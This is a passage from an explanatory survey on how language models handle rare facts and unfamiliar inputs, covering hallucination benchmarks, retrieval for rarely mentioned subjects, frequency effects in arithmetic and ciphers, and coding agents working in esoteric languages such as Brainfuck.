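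This experiment shows that whether a method looks useful can depend on which score is used. It does not show how much of today's hallucination comes from developers pursuing accuracy scores. Measuring that would require training similar models toward different scores.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a test that counts wrong answers separately from declined ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers used leading models' answers to make sure the set was hard. One question asks which type of error JavaScript reports when a program tries to delete a property through the keyword "super". Models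 answer without tools, and they are instructed that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

The questions are meant to be answerable only by experts, and much of this specialist knowledge is probably rare in training data. But the questions are not sorted by how often their answers appear in text, so the test does not measure the effect of frequency.

Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or declined. For the coal coke question, whose answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of replies in these four groups, the test has three measures:

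accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

index = 100 · (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The index is the score with a penalty of 1, so a model that declines everything gets 0. Such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 tested in November 2025, because only three had more right answers than wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, partially or not at all. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but had the best index, 4.8, because it declined more often.

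Scores have since risen a lot. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had an index of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the index is now called the net score. Some of the questions are public, so developers could have trained on them, but 86 models' scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

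The standings at the start of November 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, show that the most accurate model can still have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. That is a hallucination rate of 69%, measured as a share of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 11% and the highest net score, 54, which implies an accuracy of about 59%. The table gives approximate results per 100 questions, calculated from these rounded scores.

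| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but when it can't recall an answer, it usually guesses. With these numbers, Carbon scores higher than Fable once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.54 points. At a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 points per 100 questions and Fable about 2. Fable might decline more often if the question stated the penalty, so this comparison holds only for the test's own instructions.

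A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate. On the older version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate (1%), evidently because it declined nearly everything it couldn't answer. The rate also differs from the chance that a given answer is wrong, which is what most users care about. Leaving aside partly correct replies, about 24% of Fable's answers were wrong (22 of 90), compared with about 7% of Carbon's.

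### Finding pages about rare subjects

A model can also search instead of guessing or declining. Search works very well for short questions with a documented answer. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. This is close to the maximum, since about 3% of the test's answers are thought to be wrong.

Kandpal and colleagues found that supplying models with retrieved text made accuracy depend less on the number of relevant training documents, but did not remove the dependence. Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, proposed a rule under which the model searches only if the subject's popularity is below a threshold, and otherwise answers from memory. This saves searches and avoids cases in which an irrelevant passage causes an error on a question the model would have answered correctly from memory. But the rule uses only the subject's popularity,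 and famous subjects can have obscure facts, such as the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. Letting the model decide when to search avoids this problem only if the model can detect when its memory is unreliable, and the results on obscure artworks and papers suggest that models are often poor at this.

Part of the remaining dependence may come from the search programs. Older programs such as BM25 match the words of a question with the words of a passage. Newer ones, called dense retrievers, use a neural network to turn both into vectors and look for passages whose vectors are close to the question's. The network learns from text, so, like a language model, it represents rare names poorly. For instance, it may give the popes John X and John XIX nearly the same vector.

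In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a dense retriever for rare subjects. They generated questions from Wikidata statements about subjects with few page views and turned each question into a vector. A second model then tried to reconstruct the question from its vector alone. The researchers kept only the questions it reconstructed successfully, on the theory that a retriever can learn from them more easily, and used about 22,000 of them to train Contriever, an existing retriever. The table shows how often the answer to a PopQA question appeared in the first ten passages retrieved. Rare subjects have a frequency of 10 to 100, and common ones above 10,000.

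| Search program | Rare subjects | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| NV-Embed (dense) | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| Contriever (dense) | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| RPDR (Contriever with extra training) | 74.5% | 81.3% |

BM25 did better on rare subjects than on common ones, probably because an unusual name occurs in few passages, and those tend to be the right ones. The ordinary dense retrievers did far worse on rare subjects. RPDR's extra training nearly closed this gap. Most of the gain came from training on more questions about rare subjects. Randomly chosen ones already raised Contriever to 66.8%, and the selection step added the other 7.7 points. RPDR still did poorly on names with unusual spellings, so Zhang and colleagues got better results by sending some questions to BM25 instead.

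Even RPDR missed the answer for a quarter of the rare subjects. The measure is also lenient, because it counts any passage that contains the right words as a success, even if the passage doesn't state the fact.

### Citing a source that does not support the claim

A model can find the right page and still misreport its contents. Fan and colleagues built their main test, HalluHard, to detect this. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asks two follow-up questions after each one. Outside programming, the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge takes up to five claims from each reply, retrieves the full text of their sources, and counts a claim as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge counts replies that use packages or functions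 that don't exist.

The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
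| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by about 30% for GPT-5.2. The gains were largest for research papers and medical guidelines. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attaches it to the wrong paper, so these rates don't mean that 60% of what Opus 4.5 wrote from memory was false. Citing precise sources from memory is also much harder than stating facts. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether the source existed, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time.

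Search mostly stopped the models from citing sources that don't exist. For research papers, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. Even with search, 30% of Opus 4.5's claims and 52% of GPT-5.2's lacked support in the cited source. In one typical error, a model claimed that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the real SimpleQA paper, which requires answers that don't change over time.

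This may be partly because many websites repeat a paper's title, while the details of its method may appear only in the paper itself. The models in this test also could not open PDF files from their search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedias, which are easier to read and check, so Opus 4.5's lower rate may partly reflect its choice of sources. Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. The published averages combine the two groups, so they don't show how much worse the models did on obscure papers.

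### When the source is wrong or missing

HalluHard checks claims against their sources, so it can't detect errors in the sources themselves. A model that looked up the Chicago River in Wikidata and reported the incorrect length given there, 1.6 miles, would pass. Such errors are easier to catch for common facts, because other pages will contradict the wrong one. A rare fact may appear on only one page, or on several pages copied from one another, so neither the model nor the user has an independent source to check it against.

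Better search can't help with questions whose answers aren't online, which may include a private person's birthday or a procedure that nurses teach one another on the ward. A model without other evidence should decline to answer these questions. But a search will usually still return pages about people with similar names or procedures at other hospitals, and a model that guesses when a subject seems vaguely familiar may well base its answer on them.

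## Familiar skills applied to rare inputs

A model doesn't need to have memorized the product of 23 and 18, because it can calculate it using a rule that its training text demonstrates many times. In principle, such rules work equally well on numbers, words and subjects that the text rarely mentions. Early tests found that models applied familiar rules much less accurately to rarer material. Models that think before answering have closed some of these gaps, but rare material is often harder for other reasons too, and few tests separate the effect of rarity from those other difficulties.

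### Multiplying by 24 and by 23

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested three open models on arithmetic and on converting units of time. The largest was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. All three were trained on the Pile, so the researchers could count how often each number appeared in the training text and how often terms such as "24" and "hours" appeared within five words of each other.

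In the multiplication test, the models multiplied numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, after seeing up to 16 solved examples in the prompt. The researchers ranked the first numbers by frequency and calculated

gap = accuracy for the most frequent tenth − accuracy for the least frequent tenth.

With two solved examples, GPT-J answered 36% of the multiplication questions correctly, and the gap in accuracy between the most and least frequent numbers was 78 points. It must therefore have scored at least 78% on the most frequent numbers and at most 22% on the least frequent. On addition questions, it averaged 88%, and the gap was 17 points. With 16 examples, it converted hours to minutes correctly 43% of the time, and the gap was 80 points. It converted decades to years perfectly, probably because this only requires putting a zero at the end of the number.

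These gaps are correlations, and Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. They did not change the training text, and the most frequent numbers probably include small and round ones such as 2 and 10, which are easier to multiply. Comparing numbers of similar size reduces this problem. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with the less frequent 23, but this is only one pair.

Even the "rare" numbers in this test appear millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen all of them often. A number's frequency may instead indicate how often the training text includes calculations with it. The gap rose to 90 points when the researchers ranked questions by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer, which is consistent with this explanation.

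*Adam's Law* (2026) reports a similar effect when only the wording of a question changes. Models did better on math problems and other tasks when the wording was more common. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that common wordings are more predictable to models, but it only hypothesizes that this predictability leads to better answers. Models may also do better because common wordings are clearer.

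### How a probable answer can displace the right one

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would favor probable text even on tasks with exactly one right answer. Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "cot" becomes "eqv", and decoding moves each letter back two places.

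By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) · P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output accounts for the input, and the second measures how probable the output is as ordinary text. Only "cot" encodes to "eqv", so the first factor should be zero for every other word and the second should not matter. But if a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, its first factor will be above zero for some other words. Suppose it is 0.9 for "cot" and 0.02 for "cat", and "cat" is 100 times as probable in ordinary text. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the model answers "cat". If it had learned the cipher well enough to lower 0.02 to 0.001, the ratio would be 0.9 to 0.1 and it would answer "cot". The formula describes the problem the model has to solve, but the model need not carry out this calculation to solve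 it.

To test the prediction, the researchers took 100 sentences from news stories, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by replacing words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then by shuffling the result. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Its mistakes often produced more familiar words. In one sentence it turned "Annathon" into "Annabeth" and "Copyright" into "Prophetic".

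McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare versions of a task than on common versions that are equally complex. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Other version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Calculate a formula | 9/5 · x + 32 | 33% | 7/5 · x + 31 | 0% |
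| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending | 82% | Descending | 80% |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the second has no special use. Sorting numbers serves as a control. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself.

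The cipher results are also good evidence that complexity is not the cause. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. However, GPT-4 did not score highest on 13, which is by far the most common of the three. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of shifts.

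They used simple prompts and claimed only that rare tasks and improbable answers are harder for models, not that models can't handle them. Many of these scores left a lot of room for improvement.

### The same ciphers after models learned to think

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was among the first models trained to think at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of o1, which did about equally well on the common and rare versions of these tasks. For example, it scored 100% on acronyms from first letters and 99.9% on acronyms from second letters. But its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On shift ciphers, it scored 47% for the least probable sentences and 92% for the most probable.

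Scores near 100% can hide a difference between the common and rare versions of a task, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with i, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. On shift ciphers, it decoded probable sentences equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but did better with the more common 13 when the sentences were less probable. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a probable answer can make up for applying the rule imperfectly. The model also did far more thinking on the rare versions of ciphers and acronyms, but not on the rare versions of the other three tasks.

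Later models handle uncommon shifts well, at least on short and probable text. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) had models decode 625 seven-letter strings, mostly words, spread evenly over all 25 shifts. With a plain step-by-step prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 94% and 98%, depending on how much reasoning it used, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 80%. At its best, o3-mini made 10 mistakes, so it correctly decoded at least 98% of the strings that used the 22 uncommon shifts, even if all 10 mistakes were among them. However, the test included only strings to which an older model assigned high probability, so it does not show whether improbable answers still cause errors.

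*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an older model, could decode ordinary English and nonsense words after each letter had been shifted 3, 6 or 9 places along the alphabet. The model listed the letter substitutions before giving each decoded text. It decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of the English texts at shifts of 3, 6 and 9, but only 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense texts. The common shift of 3 therefore helped only when the answer was ordinary English. Each figure comes from 25 texts, so the differences among the nonsense scores may be due to chance.

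Another prompt allowed only a table of letter substitutions and the answer. GPT-4o's readable tables were always correct, but at a shift of 9, only 2% of its English texts were correct, averaged over encoding and decoding. It could list the substitutions but failed to apply them consistently.

Tests with other ciphers show that factors besides rarity also make decoding difficult. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave models three encoded texts with their solutions. The models had to work out the rule and use it to decode another text. The texts averaged 134 characters, and a single wrong character counted as failure. The table gives the percentage of texts decoded correctly.

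| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot13 (shift of 13) | 83 | 73 | 60 |
| Atbash (a becomes z, b becomes y) | 75 | 59 | 79 |
| Reversed text | 64 | 11 | 15 |
| Vigenère (shifts set by a keyword) | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| DualAvgCode (designed for the test) | 5 | 24 | 50 |

Atbash is less common in text than shift ciphers, yet o1 did better on it than on Rot13. All three models nearly always failed on Vigenère, although the cipher is famous, because they had to find the keyword as well as the method. o1 decoded half the texts in DualAvgCode, but this cipher is based on an example that OpenAI published with o1, which may have helped.

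Some rare ciphers also produce much longer text. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), a message in the Bacon cipher takes nearly eight times as many tokens as the original. The paper attributes models' failures on this cipher to both its rarity and the extra length, but its results don't show how much each contributes.

### Drawing conclusions about little-known things

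Knowledge and reasoning are even harder to separate in tasks other than ciphers. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) tests whether models can draw simple conclusions about unfamiliar things. Its dataset, LINT, has 108,000 statements based on 417 rules. A language model proposed names to fill in each rule, and the researchers used another model to rank them by probability. Improbable names went into the long-tail half and probable ones into the common half, so "long tail" here refers to low probability under a model rather than a low count in training text.

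One common statement says that if a bag has trouble holding a clarinet, an upright piano can't fit in it. Its long-tail counterpart replaces the clarinet with a pandeiro, a Brazilian hand drum, and the piano with a dhak, a large drum from Bengal. Models had to judge whether the conclusion followed. They saw each statement in 13 question formats and got credit for it only if they answered all 13 correctly.

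GPT-4 scored 23.6% on common statements and 18.7% on long-tail ones, a relative drop of 21%. People, who were told to check their answers with a search engine, scored 83% and 82%. The strict scoring makes GPT-4 look worse than it would on single questions. If its answers to the 13 formats were independent, its scores would correspond to about 89% and 88% per question. This conversion is rough because the answers are not independent, but it suggests that the difference on a single question was small.

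Some of the drop may also come from missing knowledge, as the paper acknowledges. A model that hasn't learned how large a dhak is can't judge whether the drum fits in the bag, however well it reasons about sizes. People could look up the size. Giving the model both drums' sizes in the prompt would test its reasoning alone.

### Learning a procedure from other examples

To reason about rare inputs, models need to have learned general procedures rather than separate answers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this in the training data of two Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much a training document raised or lowered the probability of a given answer. It ranked 5 million documents by influence for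 40 factual questions and 40 math questions per model. The math questions involved arithmetic, slopes of lines and simple equations.

For 55% of the factual questions, the smaller model's 500 most influential documents included one with the answer. The figure for the larger model was 30%, partly because its questions were more obscure. For math questions, the figures were 7.4% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one.

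The documents that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to slope questions with different numbers. Many of them explained how to calculate a slope or did so in code. One contained a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. Such a document helps with any pair of points, including pairs that no training document mentions. There was mostly no such overlap for factual questions.

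The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the documents in the sample that contained answers to some calculation steps were not among the most influential. They chose math tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate, so the result may not extend to skills that models have learned less well.

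This result is compatible with the gaps Razeghi and colleagues found, because a model can learn a general procedure and still make more mistakes when applying it to less familiar numbers, just as GPT-4o made mistakes even with a correct table of letters. The result also gives a reason to expect some transfer to rare programming languages such as Brainfuck.

### Centuries-old ciphers

In autumn 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. *‘Mixed feelings’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times (2026), describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. According to The News International's *AI decodes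 Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model transcribed the symbols from one blurry reproduction in a 1969 journal and broke the code. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers and checked Church's solution, said people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

If nobody had published a solution, the models could not have recalled one from their training text. They had to apply general methods to a cipher that few people had studied. This is much harder than decoding a shift cipher with a known shift, which GPT-4 usually failed to do in 2023 unless the shift was common.

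However, these successes are weak evidence about whether models still favor probable answers. The solution to a historical cipher is usually meaningful text, such as a military report in French, so a preference for probable text helps to find it. Codebreakers rely on the same preference when they reject a key that produces gibberish. In the tests with shuffled sentences and nonsense words, the right answer is improbable text, so this preference can lead a model to a wrong answer. A model that can run code could avoid this problem by writing a short decoding program, which works equally well on any text.

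The model also had hours to try possibilities and discard those that failed. Church told AFP that AI mostly brings persistence. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) describes that model's 44-minute solution of a 370-year-old cipher. It likewise attributes the solution, and AI's results in mathematics, to AI's strength at searching and testing. But readers question that solution in comments below the post. The cipher is only two lines long, and a cipher that short can have several plausible readings, so a fluent one is weak evidence that the model found the right key.

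News reports also tend to cover successes, and they leave out how often models failed or produced a convincing but false solution. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is less data relevant to them. This could mean models still depend on common material, but human codebreakers also have little to work with when all they have is a short message in an otherwise unknown code.

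## Programming languages with little public code

Programming languages are a good test of whether models can apply a familiar skill to rare material, because a programmer can solve the same problem in Python or in a rare language such as Brainfuck, and running the program shows whether it works. In 2026, models that solved every problem in a set in Python solved almost none in rare languages when they had only their memory and a manual. The best agents then solved nearly all the problems in those languages. An agent is a model that works in steps with tools, for example by running a program, reading the result and revising the code.

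### Eighty problems in five strange languages

EsoLang-Bench (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026, revised in May) has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program counts as correct only if its output matches exactly on all six of a problem's tests. Five models wrote programs in five rare languages, using each language's documentation but no tools. For each language, the table gives the number of GitHub repositories tagged with it and the most problems any model solved under any of five prompting methods.

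| Language | How it works | Repositories | Most problems solved (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary language, for comparison | 684,596 | 80 |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands act on a strip of memory cells | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a grid, and execution can turn in four directions | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | Functions act on functions, with no variables | 25 | 1 |
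| Shakespeare | Programs are plays whose dialogue does the arithmetic | 11 | 2 |

Python has about 340 times as many repositories as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved all 80 problems in Python. In the rare languages, the best scores ranged from 0% to 11%, and every solved problem came from the easiest level.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Examples can help more when a rare language resembles a common one. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Sharma and Chopra tested four other languages, including Pyth, which is based on Python. They reported that examples raised accuracy on Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%.

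### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

Each of Brainfuck's memory cells holds a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, while `+` and `-` change the current cell by one. A comma reads a character into the cell, and a period prints the cell as a character. Commands between square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero. Sharma and Chopra give this example of a model's first attempt at adding two integers:

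`,>,[<+>-]<.`

The program reads one character into the first cell and another into the second. The loop adds 1 to the first cell and subtracts 1 from the second until the second reaches 0. The first cell then holds the sum, and the program prints it.

This is a sensible way to add two cells, but the program fails on the input "5 7". Brainfuck reads characters, not numbers, and the code for the character "5" is 53. The next character is the space, with code 32. The program adds these two codes, never reaches the 7, and prints character number 85, a capital U, instead of 12. (The paper lists a different output, apparently by mistake.)

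A correct Brainfuck program for adding two integers must skip the space between them, turn character codes into digits, and print the answer one digit at a time. The tests also include 999 + 1 and −50 + −25, which don't fit in single cells, so the program needs several cells per number, a way to carry digits, and a record of the sign. Cells have no names, and one missing `>` makes every later command act on the wrong cell. In Python, `print(sum(map(int, input().split())))` is a complete solution. In a later test, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a correct Brainfuck program that was 24,500 characters long.

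### What agents did differently

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to six agents but dropped Unlambda because its interpreter ran code too slowly. The agents worked through all 80 problems in order, could run code as often as they liked, and could reuse files from earlier problems. They could submit up to three solutions per problem, and after each one they saw only how many of the six tests it had passed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

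| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

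These results are stable. The researchers ran every agent three times on each language, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two.

The two strongest agents wrote little Brainfuck themselves. Opus 4.6 solved the first three problems by hand, but its handwritten program for adding two integers failed. It then wrote a Python library to generate Brainfuck code, and the resulting 24,500-character program passed all six tests. The library tracks the pointer, so if the pointer is at cell 3 and the next step needs cell 11, it writes eight `>` symbols. Other functions copy numbers, store them digit by digit and handle branches. Opus reused the library for later problems, and GPT-5.4 built a similar one. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, which their prompt did not suggest.

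To test how much the generators mattered, the researchers made both agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus then solved 27 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. The generator's language mattered much less. With JavaScript instead of Python, Opus solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, they solved 55 and 79.

The ban on generators also removed the agents' shell access, so some of the drop may come from losing the ability to run other commands. In their summary of the study, Sharma and colleagues report that the ban barely affected results in Shakespeare, which suggests that losing the shell was not a great handicap in itself. They report the same for Whitespace and attribute this to agents not needing a generator there. But the paper's appendix describes a Whitespace generator that Opus built before its first problem, so the Whitespace result is hard to interpret.

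Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with at most 5 in the earlier test. Much of this gain probably came from being able to test and revise its code over many turns. The test materials had also changed. For example, the earlier Whitespace interpreter rejected programs with visible characters, while the agents' instructions said that the language ignores them. The earlier score of zero on Whitespace may therefore have been slightly too low, but most of the failed programs would probably have failed anyway, because models mixed in English text, whose spaces count as commands.

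### Advice and a library for weaker agents

Weaker agents might fail because they don't think of writing a generator, or because they can't write one that works. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them written advice based on Opus's work. The advice told them to generate the code from Python, store numbers as separate digits, and test many inputs before submitting. In another condition, the agents also received working helper code from the strongest agents, but no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

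| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made little difference, so Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini mainly lacked the ability to build the tools. The Brainfuck library handles the pointer, decimal arithmetic and printing, which are most of what makes the language awkward. With it, these two agents could solve most of the problems, but Haiku still could not.

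More test runs did not make up for this either. When the researchers varied the number of runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited, Opus solved more problems with a higher limit in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near zero in both.

### Rarity and difficulty

The six agents did worst on Brainfuck, the most common of the four languages, which suggests that rarity was not the main obstacle. Their average scores were 84% for Whitespace, 48% for Shakespeare, 48% for Befunge-98 and 35% for Brainfuck. All six did better on Whitespace than on Brainfuck, and five did better on Shakespeare, which has 11 repositories, than on Brainfuck.

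Repository counts are a rough measure of how common a language is, but counting files gives nearly the same order. Sharma and colleagues searched a collection of public code and found about 100,000 Python files for every Brainfuck file, a million for every Whitespace or Befunge-98 file, and ten million for every Shakespeare file. Repository counts put Brainfuck only 340 times behind Python, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the method. By either count, Brainfuck is the most common of the four and Shakespeare the rarest.

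The design of the languages explains the agents' results better. Whitespace has commands that read, add, divide and print whole numbers. So does Shakespeare, where the line "Listen to your heart" reads a number and "Open your heart" prints one. An agent that has written a short program to turn named commands into spaces and tabs can treat Whitespace as a fairly ordinary language. In Brainfuck, it must first build number handling from single-step commands.

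Sharma and Chopra argue that rarity is the main cause of the low scores in the test without tools, citing the kinds of errors GPT-5.4 made. Its Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs were usually valid but often gave wrong output, while 70% to 100% of its programs in the other three languages were invalid and never ran. The researchers interpret this as a divide between rare and very rare languages. However, GPT-5.4's Whitespace programs were mostly invalid, even though Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98. Valid programs are also easier to write in some languages than in others. A Brainfuck interpreter rejects a program only if its brackets don't match, so a model can write valid Brainfuck without knowing the language well.

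Sharma and Chopra also argue that difficulty alone can't explain the results, because models have solved olympiad problems and made new discoveries in mathematics. Those successes show that models can do hard things, but they don't show that models could write long Brainfuck programs without tools if the language were common. A person who knew Brainfuck well would probably also prefer to generate the code with a tool. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a proper test would need invented languages of equal complexity that appear in training at different frequencies.

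Rarity probably still matters, because the best agents solved the problems by doing most of the work in Python, JavaScript or Rust, which they know well. But they did solve them, so a low score without tools is weak evidence of what the same model can do in a rare language when it can run code.

### Why the agents' scores are so far apart

The six agents scored much closer together on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 real issues from popular Python projects. Their scores ranged from 73.0% to 79.6%, a spread of 6.6 points, compared with 88.4 points on the four rare languages. Sharma and colleagues conclude that large differences in ability don't show up on tests in familiar languages. The spread was also wide on two other common tests, at 33.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 43.5 on LiveCodeBench v6, but the LiveCodeBench spread comes mostly from Haiku, since the other five agents scored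 within 3.2 points of one another.

Some of the spread could come from the software that connects each model to its tools. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, and Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode. But Opus outscored Haiku by 62 points when both ran in Claude Code, so most of the spread must have another cause. GPT-5.4 also outscored GPT-5.4 mini by 67 points in Codex, although the researchers set GPT-5.4 to a higher reasoning effort, which could explain part of that gap.

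The researchers also reran Opus and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode on Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and each solved only one or two fewer problems per language. They did not run the weaker agents in different software, so Kimi, the lowest scorer and the only model they tested solely in OpenCode, might have done better in other software. Without Kimi, the spread would be 75 points.

Access to tools does not guarantee a high score. In March 2026, Sharma and Chopra reported that Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems, whereas GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 98.8% in the June study. The procedure changed between the two tests, and the model may have changed too, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

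The structure of the test also widens the spread. Most of the Brainfuck problems need the same few parts, such as code for reading and printing numbers. An agent that builds these early can reuse them, while one that never gets them to work fails nearly everything. If Sonnet's scores on Whitespace and Shakespeare stayed the same, the helper library would raise its total from 212 to 278 of the 320 problems, the same as Opus's. Whether an agent builds one good set of tools can therefore account for the 21-point gap between the two models. The issues in SWE-bench Verified are separate tasks, so solving one helps little with the next.

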